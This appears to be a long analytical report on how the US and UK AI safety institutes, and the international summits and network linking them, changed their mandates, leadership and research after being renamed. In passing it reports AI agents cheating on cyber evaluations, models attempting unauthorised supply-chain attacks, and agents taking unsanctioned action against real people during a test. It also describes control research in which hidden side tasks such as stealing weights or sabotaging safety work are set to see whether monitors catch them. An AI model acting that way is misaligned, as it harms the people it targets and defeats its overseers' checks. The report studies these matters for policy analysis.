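The "other" entry is a page that NIST has apparently rewritten to mention the name change. The list is also incomplete, as it omits the May 2026 testing agreements and older items may have been removed. Although the two periods are about equally long, the totals therefore do not prove that the institute became three times as productive, but they do make it hard to argue that it almost stopped publishing.

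Guidance and measurement research tied with joint work as the largest group in the first period and was the largest in the second. Some of the newest items are about safety without being labelled as such. One draft guide covers "uplift", meaning how much a model improves someone's ability to do a task, such as making a weapon. Another publication gives key practices for handling incidents that occur while developers are training and evaluating models. CAISI also studied how agents cheat in evaluations to get higher scores.

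The four assessments of Chinese models are the clearest addition. The first covered several DeepSeek models, and the second covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026. The other two covered GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in June and August 2026. At least DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. The Action Plan set this subject by directing the government to study how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. NIST's slides list a CAISI project titled "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives".

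Somebody should check these models, because Americans can download them and nobody can recall them afterwards. But the assessments do little for the coordination problem the institute began with. Capability tests mostly show how close a rival is rather than how careful it is, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing how close rivals are can make the race more dangerous. Tests of how easily attackers can hijack a Chinese model are more useful, since they reveal something about its safeguards. In its slides, though, NIST uses them to show how much more vulnerable Chinese models are than American ones.

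The institute has published assessments of Chinese models under its own name, while its memoranda with American developers provide for "confidential sharing of evaluation results". Confidentiality is reasonable for a model that is not yet on sale, and it lets a developer fix a weakness before attackers hear about it. But readers of the published assessments learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models and little about those of American ones, whatever the unpublished results are.

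### More agreements, but decisions elsewhere

On 5 May 2026, the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, raising the number of companies with agreements from two to five. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do if an attacker bypassed its safeguards. The new agreements support testing in classified settings.

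NIST says it renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Action Plan. Their stated purposes include supporting voluntary product improvements and giving the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The companies still give the government access to their models before release, but part of what the government wants to learn has changed.

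The consortium under the institute grew from more than 200 organisations in early 2024 to more than 290 in March 2026. It also lost "safety" from its name. In slides from that month, NIST already calls it the "AI Consortium" and promises a "re-envisioned" version.

Four weeks after the May agreements, Trump signed an order that gave the most sensitive testing decisions to other agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. *Trump signs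 business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence requirement.

The order does not name CAISI, and it mentions NIST only as an agency through which other departments consult the commerce secretary. The omission is less significant than it looks, because CAISI's mandate has it lead only unclassified tests, and it chairs a taskforce on national-security testing that includes the NSA. Still, the commerce department had announced an office in 2023 to lead the government's work on AI safety, and by 2026 the president had assigned the most consequential judgement about a new model to an intelligence agency.

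Other decisions bypassed the institute. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the directive later that month, when Lutnick was satisfied with the company's safety plan. The institute is part of the same department and exists to test such models, but it did not play a central role, according to 张's report on a Chinese financial news site, *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*. The report also cites CNBC as noting that the White House left CAISI off its list of agencies for Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities. These accounts are second-hand, but they fit the text of the June order.

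### The "Super Intelligence" order and the task force

The White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, led to the institute's present name. Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then asked followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won about 65% of more than 50,000 votes. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order directs agencies to use the term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but gives it the same definition that AI already has in US law. Older rules, contracts and grants are exempt.

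NIST complied the day after Trump signed the order by editing the page now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), its general introduction to AI. CAISI took its present name, CAISSI. Every federal agency had to change its vocabulary, so the name would have changed even if the staff had worked only on safety all year. The new name is therefore almost worthless as evidence about CAISSI.

The politics around the order are more informative. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House describes the country as "in a race" that "we intend to win". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the heads of several AI companies signed a separate accord on the day of the order. The Associated Press, in a story Fortune published as *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), described the accord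 as voluntary and as a way for the industry to police itself.

That story was about the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Clayton leads it, and its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Trump wants it to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests. None of the members named in the story comes from the Commerce Department or NIST. The task force has no formal authority over the institute, but it gives people outside the department another place to settle questions that might once have gone to the institute.

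### Money, staff and directors

There is little evidence about the institute's funding. The administration proposed cuts to NIST in 2025, and Axios argued that resources would show better than the name how much the administration cared. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out, in a statement by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, that the president's budget would maintain funding for AI research. A budget could do this and still cut the rest of the agency. Neither source gives a figure for the institute itself. In March 2026, NIST asked its advisory committee how to speed up the recruitment of talented AI researchers, which suggests it wanted more than it had.

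The institute's parent agency, NIST, was also short of permanent leaders. Burkhardt was its acting director when he presented the renaming to the advisory committee (*NIST Announcements*, 2025), and six of the seven officials on his slide about leadership changes also held acting positions.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the hiring process. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had called the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The department did not publicly cite this dispute as its reason, but according to 张's summary, the *Washington Post* reported that Burns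 had to leave because of having worked at Anthropic.

Fall had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and been a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, so the choice does not look like a reward for loyalty alone. Burns's exit is more worrying because, if the *Post* is right, a quarrel between the administration and one of the companies being tested decided who would run the tests.

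Fall resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting head. A department official told reporters that everybody had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was interim. In April, though, the department's spokesman had introduced Fall as "the next Director" in a statement that did not suggest the appointment was interim. Officials expected to name a successor within weeks. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the resignation left federal oversight of AI without a permanent head when new models were raising hard questions every few weeks.

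### The same mission under another name?

In June 2025, before anybody could know what CAISI would do, many people thought that little had changed. FedScoop and ARI's president, Brad Carson, were both responding to a press release. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the office's primary role to be "more or less the same", since it would go on evaluating models, writing guidance and making voluntary agreements. Carson welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and asked lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority. ARI had reason to be generous, because the institute had just escaped deep cuts and needed support from both parties.

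Later events have given them some support. Three more developers agreed to testing, and the institute got access to unreleased models with their safeguards removed, which is about as much access as an outside tester can ask for. It has also kept working with safety researchers, including the British institute and the nonprofits METR (which studies dangerous AI capabilities) and SecureBio (which studies biological risks).

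The narrower list of risks can also be defended. Biological weapons and cyberattacks could kill or harm a great many people, and tests for them give clearer answers than tests for risks such as harm to democracy. If the institute had spread the same small staff over every founding risk, it might have done all of them badly. The move to national security also kept one of the three kinds of risk in the institute's 2024 strategy.

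In July, a month after the milder first piece, Carvao (2025) saw the change of name as a pivot from a vision of AI governance centred on long-term risks and public accountability to one that put "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". "Above all" is too strong a description of the institute's tests, many of which would be just as useful to a government that cared only about safety. But the phrase describes the five focus areas well and the mandate on foreign regulation even better.

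The defence based on limited staff also does not fully account for the new mandate, because the administration added tasks as well as removing them. The new tasks concern market adoption, competition with China, foreign influence and resistance to other countries' laws, and nearly all of them serve the administration's economic or strategic aims.

The institute's change looks more like drift towards the president's priorities than capture by the companies. Some of the changes help the companies, such as the guidelines on distillation. But the same department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and it apparently turned away a director because of ties to the company. As Pfeffer and Salancik would expect, the institute has moved towards the patron that controls its budget, its mandate and the director's job. The companies control access to the models, and they have continued to grant it.

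### The six signs applied

| Sign | Evidence since June 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Written mandate** | Public safety, individual rights and global coordination on safety are gone; competition and resistance to foreign rules are in | Clear drift |
| **Tasks and outputs** | Testing and guidance continue; work on Chinese models and adoption has joined them | Mostly continuity, with some drift |
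| **Money and staff** | No clear trend in the institute's own budget; NIST is looking for researchers | Unknown |
| **Reporting line and appointments** | The institute is still part of NIST, but politics seems to have affected one appointment, and it has had no stable leadership | Some drift |
| **Partners and access** | Five developers instead of two; safety nonprofits and the British institute still work with it | Continuity |
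| **Conduct in a conflict** | No known case in which the institute published a finding that hurt the administration or an American developer | Untested |

The drift in the mandate has lasted about a year and a half, through a change of director and a second renaming, so it is more than one official's experiment. The institute's purpose has changed more than its work. Its founding work on dangerous capabilities has survived and probably grown. Developers can still get a competent outside check for biological or cyber risks, but people worried about AI and civil rights have lost an ally at the institute.

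The good result on partners and access also depends on the last row. Companies may be opening their models because they trust the tests, or because the institute publishes little that could embarrass them. If the institute published a critical report on an American frontier model and the developer still submitted its next model for testing as usual, that would be strong evidence that trust is the reason.

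## Did the UK institute's work change when "safety" became "security"?

The British institute kept its chair, most of its research and the abbreviation AISI when it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025. The government had set it up in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. By February 2024, AISI had hired 23 researchers and begun testing models before their release. At the end of that year, it published two joint evaluations with its American counterpart, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

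### What the minister dropped, added and kept

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained the name change in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament. He argued that Britain could not grow rich from AI without dealing with its risks. He also said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", which, if true, means the institute's work did not change.

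Kyle said that the team's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Freedom of speech had never been one of its tasks, although the planned tests for disinformation and harm to democracy came close. But its tasks had included bias. In 2023 the UK government listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate, and suggested that the institute might build tools to find bias in training data. Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute* reported at the time that the tests would cover everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

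So "always" is wrong about the institute's plans but closer to the truth about its work. AISI's first technical results, published in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. No post on its blog from before the renaming has bias or discrimination in its title. Ministers had given the institute the task that Kyle removed, but its staff had hardly started it, judging by what they published.

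He also said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge supports people who develop remedies for bias, which is useful but doesn't replace a tester with early access to the most advanced models. In July 2026 the government broke up the department, and didn't say in its announcement where the challenge would move.

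The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Kyle gave fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of such crimes. He also promised closer work with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the defence ministry's science laboratory. The link with policing was newer than this security work, since the founders had already planned to test whether AI systems could help people commit cybercrime and to draw on defence and intelligence experts.

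Kyle kept the most contested part of the founding mission. He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and said the institute would be critical to studying this. He used "security" to cover almost any serious harm to the country or its citizens. In the 2023 paper, "AI security" had meant only the protection of AI systems from attack, theft and leaks, and an institute limited to that would have lost most of its work.

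The mission statement has changed too. The founders wanted "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The government's page *AI Security Institute* now describes the mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The new statement doesn't mention humanity, although the institute still publishes much that anyone can use.

### The research agenda of May 2025

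Within a month of the renaming, AISI was advertising for researchers to counter misuse and for others to counter loss of control, in two teams called Control and Alignment. This continued earlier work. According to WiredGov, the institute had advertised in January 2024 for someone to lead tests of whether models could copy or improve themselves without control.

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* followed in May 2025. It covers six areas of risk: cyberattacks, science that could help make weapons, autonomous systems, human influence, crime and societal resilience. The first four come almost directly from the 2023 plans. Bias is missing, even from the work on societal resilience, which deals with overreliance on AI, unstable markets, lost jobs and the use of AI in critical infrastructure. The agenda is broader than the institute's name suggests, since lost jobs fall outside the ordinary meaning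 of security.

The criminal misuse team's first tests were fairly simple. Staff and government partners wrote questions asking for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. They reworded and repeated the questions to make a large set, put them to a range of models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. Many substantial answers would mean that the developer had not trained its model well enough to refuse. The tests used only single text questions and measured whether a model would help, not how good its help was. The team planned to compare people using AI with people using only an internet search.

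Control research assumes that a developer cannot fully trust its own model and looks for ways to stop the model doing harm anyway, so it has little to do with criminals. AISI's staff built imitations of the code and computer systems inside AI companies. They give an AI agent an ordinary programming job in these imitations and a hidden "side task", such as stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or sabotaging safety research. Then they see whether the monitoring catches the side task. The alignment team works on the harder problem of training AI systems that would not attempt such things. It started with honesty, since a dishonest system could hide whatever else was wrong with it.

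Three months after the institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, it was studying how to keep superintelligent systems honest. This suggests that the change had not pushed out the founders' worries about loss of control.

But the closer ties with national security mean that outsiders have to accept part of the institute's programme on trust. The institute left its work on dangerous science out of the published agenda, and it said that the full scope of its methods and objectives was too sensitive to publish.

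### Ninety-seven blog posts

The institute's blog gives a rough idea of the work its staff did, rather than the work planned in its agenda. The blog has 25 posts from February 2024 to the renaming and 72 from March 2025 to 26 October 2026. The table groups them based on their titles and summaries.

| Main subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Models that misbehave or escape control, and how to oversee them | 2 | 18 |
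| Cyberattacks and other crime | 1 | 11 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 8 |
| Everything else, including safeguards, biology, testing methods and partnerships | 20 | 35 |
| **Total** | **25** | **72** |

Posts about misbehaving models rose from 8% of the total to 25%, and posts about cyberattacks and crime from 4% to 15%. The new name would explain the second increase, but the first is larger. Some of the growth reflects the institute's age, because a new organisation spends much of its first year announcing partnerships and explaining what it does. Several posts could also go in more than one row, and a post about a job advert or bounty programme counts as much as one about a year of research. The table is too coarse for fine distinctions, but it rules out the idea that crime and national security displaced research on loss of control.

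Work on people and society also continued. AISI studied whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, published a large persuasion experiment in *Science*, and examined how the phrasing of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter. In February 2026, the institute and the government's new Future of Work Unit measured how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. This project has no obvious connection with risk and looks more like a move towards the government's economic aims.

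The institute's later research went further into oversight. In 2026 it tested whether models would sabotage safety research, whether agents could break out of the closed environments used to test them, and how well the monitors used inside AI companies withstand attack. In May, the institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examined how well current oversight methods would work as models become more capable, and what could weaken them.

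The institute also funds other researchers. In October 2024 it offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on making society more resilient to AI, and it announced 20 winners after the renaming. Its larger Alignment Project funds research on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to design systems that would not attempt them, according to AISI's *Our priority research areas*. By February 2026 the project had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 grantees.

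### More money and more staff

| Period | Funding | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million | Initial investment in the Taskforce, not an annual budget |
| 2024–25 to the end of the decade | The Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year | Pledge by ministers in 2023, provided that the institute could show it still needed the money |
| 2025–26 | £66 million a year | The institute's own figure |
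| October 2026 | £120 million extra | New investment in the 2026 Budget |

The £66 million figure comes from AISI's *About* page, which also lists more than 100 technical staff. In May 2024 the technical team had just over 30 researchers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, a notice about a strategist leaving the institute, says the whole institute grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in the two years to 2026.

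The government announced the extra £120 million on 23 October 2026, after incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had raised safety fears, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. If spent in a single year, the money would nearly triple the institute's budget, while over three years it would add £40 million a year, or about 60%. The £500 million from the same Budget, cited in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

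None of these figures separates spending on crime from spending on loss of control, so they cannot show how the institute's priorities have shifted. But with three times as many technical staff, the institute could start working on crime without moving people off its older work.

### New directors and a move to the Cabinet Office

Ollie Ilott, the institute's first director, became interim director general for AI at the technology department in August 2025. A government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists both "AI opportunities" and the institute among the post's responsibilities, so the official who oversaw the testers also had the job of promoting the technology.

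Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced Ilott as interim director. Under Beaumont, the institute published several of its studies on control, sabotage and misalignment, and awarded its alignment grants. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* had taken his appointment as a step towards defence and away from safety. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but Beaumont's background was a better indication of whom the government trusts than of what the institute would research.

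In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of the British government. Responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector moved with it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Burnham also created an AI Taskforce to drive the overall strategy and "unlock the opportunities" of AI. Ilott leads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), though it is a different body from the Taskforce of 2023.

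Before the move, the institute already shared a department with the people promoting AI, so the conflict between their jobs was not new. The move put the institute closer to the prime minister, which makes it easier for the directors to deliver bad news. But the news is also more awkward, because the Cabinet Office is now in charge of getting civil servants to use the products the institute tests.

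Henry de Zoete became director in August and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had helped to establish the institute, and Burnikell had been head of safety in the 2023 Taskforce that preceded it, according to the government's biography *Nate Burnikell*. Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026) reports that de Zoete had also advised Conservative ministers, been digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, and taken a part-time government post as AI and investment adviser in March 2026. A Labour government is unlikely to have chosen him out of party loyalty. His interest in investment is a better reason for concern, although his part in founding the institute suggests he cares about its original purpose.

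Jade Leung's two jobs show how closely the government had linked testing AI with promoting it. Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and, from August 2025, also the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Leung gave up both posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the new Taskforce. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister thanked Leung for building up the institute and for establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country.

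### The letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham about the pace of AI development (2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham read two passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

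In the first passage, the directors reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement). In the second, they warned, again stressing their uncertainty, that if development continued as it was, AI might improve faster than people's means of overseeing and controlling it, and that serious harm could follow. They made no request in either passage.

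In response, Burnham called for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, that developers should be open about risks, and that independent experts should be able to check how well developers manage those risks. The Prime Minister's Office said the institute would publish details of new international standards, offer its expertise to other countries and help companies with independent evaluations.

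The letter is weaker evidence of the institute's independence than it looks, because the directors were telling a prime minister something he was ready to hear. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for its presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date of the letter. He told the MPs that people in the companies had said intervention was needed.

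The letter is much better evidence of the institute leaders' priorities. Almost two years after the renaming, they chose to warn the prime minister about losing control of AI, the concern that the new name seemed to play down.

### Testing companies that can refuse

The institute has no legal power to make developers share their models, so its early access depends on their goodwill. The UK government named Google DeepMind among the institute's partners at its launch, and the founding paper raised the possibility of companies lending it staff.

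The government wants other things from the same companies. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, the month of the renaming, and another with OpenAI in July, both about economic growth and using AI in public services. These memoranda set out intentions and are not purchases, but they still give ministers a reason to avoid a quarrel with the companies. The institute also has research agreements with AI companies, including one with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and one with Microsoft from May 2026. Anthropic is among the funders of the Alignment Project, according to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, though that money goes to outside researchers and does not pay for the tests.

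Suppose the institute's staff break a model's safeguards a week before its release. They can tell the developer privately, which lets it repair the fault and keeps relations friendly, but then rival developers learn nothing about its precautions. If they publish instead, the developer may withhold its next model, and a minister about to announce a deal with the company may be annoyed. The staff know this before they start writing, so no official has to order them to keep quiet.

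Companies are also under pressure to cooperate with the institute. One that wants to sell to the British government would look bad if it shut out the government's testers. Developers also benefit from the tests, because the institute's specialists find faults before attackers do. For example, AISI tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that screens for harmful requests and answers. A government that uses AI in its own offices also has good reason to want honest results.

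The institute's publications suggest that goodwill has not kept it from reporting unfavourable findings about companies' models. In July 2026, AISI reported that models cheated in every one of its tests of cyber capability. In September, it published a report that OpenAI can hardly have welcomed, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. (A supply-chain attack targets software or suppliers that the real victim relies on.)

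The institute also disclosed a failure of its own. During a routine cyber test, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute described changes to its security and, in October, examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. The episode embarrassed the developer, the institute and the government.

These cases may not be typical, because findings that were never published would not appear on a blog. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. It would face a harder test than any so far if it found a serious fault in a model that the Cabinet Office had just given to thousands of civil servants.

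### Where Britain and the US part ways

| Sign | Evidence in Britain since February 2025 | UK verdict | US verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Written mandate** | Bias is out, crime is in, and risks from the models themselves remain | Mild drift | Clear drift |
| **Tasks and outputs** | More research on control and alignment, alongside more on cyberattacks and crime | Continuity | Mostly continuity, with some drift |
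| **Money and staff** | £66 million a year, then £120 million extra; at least three times as many technical staff | Continuity | Unknown |
| **Reporting line and appointments** | Veterans of the founding lead it, but it shares a ministry with the work on AI adoption | Mixed | Some drift |
| **Partners and access** | Early access and foreign partnerships continue, apart from an interruption in access to US models in 2026 | Continuity | Continuity |
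| **Conduct in a conflict** | Published unwelcome findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and about its own testing | Good, but not yet tested against the government | Untested |

The UK institute has drifted from one founding task, testing models for bias, but its other changes have mostly been adaptation. Its work on cyberattacks counts as adaptation because they became a more pressing danger as models improved. The case for calling the criminal misuse team an adaptation is a little weaker, because Kyle announced it together with the new name and the government's own priorities on crime.

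The British and American institutes both now talk more about national security, and both compare Chinese models with American ones. They also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But the British government has not told its institute to fight other countries' regulations or to secure national dominance of standards. The institutes differ most clearly in what they have published about American developers, because the British institute has reported that a named American model behaved badly.

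British staff may deserve some credit for that, but their governments have also been more supportive. Rishi Sunak founded the institute, Keir Starmer's government renamed it and Burnham called it "a global asset", so three prime ministers from two parties have wanted it to do roughly the work it was founded to do. The US institute had to serve a president who had revoked the order behind its original mission.

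## What became of the summits and networks meant to join these efforts?

The British and American institutes can each test a model, but neither can decide for other governments what to do about the results. Governments could use the summits to decide that together and to agree on which dangers mattered. From 2024, their institutes could use the Network to agree on how to measure those dangers. Discussion at the summits has since shifted mostly to spreading the benefits of AI. The Network has a new name but has otherwise changed less.

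### From catastrophic harm to shared benefits

| Summit | Main agreement | Who signed or refused | Place of severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Most of the agenda |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, a ministerial statement and a set of company commitments | Ten countries and the EU signed the declaration; 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement, but China did not | Safety was one of three goals, beside innovation and inclusion |
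| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China; the US and UK refused | Part of one theme out of five |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the US, China and the UK | One pillar out of seven covers security; none covers severe risks |
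| Geneva AI Summit, June 2027 | None yet | – | "Safe use" is part of one priority out of two |

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Delegates spent much of the summit's first day on misuse, unexpected jumps in capability and loss of control. The declaration was not binding, but both the US and China signed it.

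Ministers in Seoul agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Its signatories commended the work on safety at the first two summits and moved on to access, jobs and energy use. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned against too much regulation. The US refused to sign the statement. The UK also refused, but because it found the text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security.

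A year later, the US endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), which never uses the words "safety" or "risk" but uses "voluntary" ten times. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) pointed out that the text contains no concrete commitments, which helps explain why Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel.

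*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed a decisive shift away from "theoretical hazards". The shift is real, but some of the hazards were no longer theoretical. Meserole (2026) told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that the first known malware to use AI models to write parts of its code dates from the autumn before the summit.

There is a good case for the broader agenda. Many people hoped the New Delhi summit would help middle powers shape AI and keep its benefits from going mostly to a few American and Chinese companies, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Most of the countries that endorsed the declaration have no frontier developer, so computing power and trained staff probably matter more to them than model tests. But the broader agenda did not bring in the two governments that matter most for severe risks,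 since the US and China had already signed at Bletchley, when the text was about catastrophic harm.

The series has drifted further from its founding purpose than either institute has. This was always likely, because it has no charter or permanent staff and each host can set its own priorities. The next host, Switzerland, has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). This brings back the word "safe", but applies it to how people use AI, not how companies develop it. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) also rules out any influence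 by sponsors on the agenda or the political outcomes, a sensible precaution for an event expected to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

Governments that want more oversight have acted outside the summit series. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU, fewer than signed at Bletchley, called for international oversight of frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

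### The Network without "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced its new name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The new name omits "safety", as MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The table compares the Network's 2024 mission statement with the UK government's announcement of the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

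| | November 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" | Advance the science of measuring and evaluating AI |
| **Risks** | Help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest ways to reduce them | Not mentioned |
| **Work** | Research, common testing practices, shared ways to interpret results, and help for countries at every level of development | Exchange knowledge and agree on good ways to test |
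| **Economic benefits** | Share the benefits of AI among countries | Build the trust that leads to adoption, jobs and business growth |
| **Members** | Nine countries and the EU | The same |

The US chaired the Network at its launch. The UK later became coordinator, which gives it a large say in the Network's work.

The members had tested models together before the renaming. One exercise compared results across ten languages, and another, in July 2025, examined whether agents leak private information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The British institute's two accounts of the Network's work since the renaming describe workshops, papers and guidance, but no new joint test by the whole group. Members can still test in pairs, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3.

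In San Diego, the members agreed on eight principles, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, testers should state what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and check whether a model's safeguards also work in other languages. In July 2026, the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, intended for outside testers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the document's topics as choosing a test, making results comparable, keeping records and "elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

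Unless institutes agree on test settings, governments could easily misread each other's results. Suppose a model has a one in five chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt. An institute that gives it one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. An institute that gives it ten independent attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The two governments could spend months arguing about how dangerous the model is, when the results differ only because the institutes allowed different numbers of attempts.

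The members left five questions open in San Diego. One was whether a test should come with a "risk model", an account of how what it measures could lead to real harm. Some participants objected that not all tests measure risk. By July, members had published papers on three of the five questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada about what testers should disclose, and France about what to test when time and money are short. None of these papers is about risk models, although the Network's main purpose in 2024 was to understand risks.

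On one reading, the technical focus has left the Network without its political purpose, because its members can agree on how to count a model's successes without having to decide together how many should worry them. The 2024 statement did at least include a plan to facilitate shared approaches to interpreting test results, which is much closer to political work.

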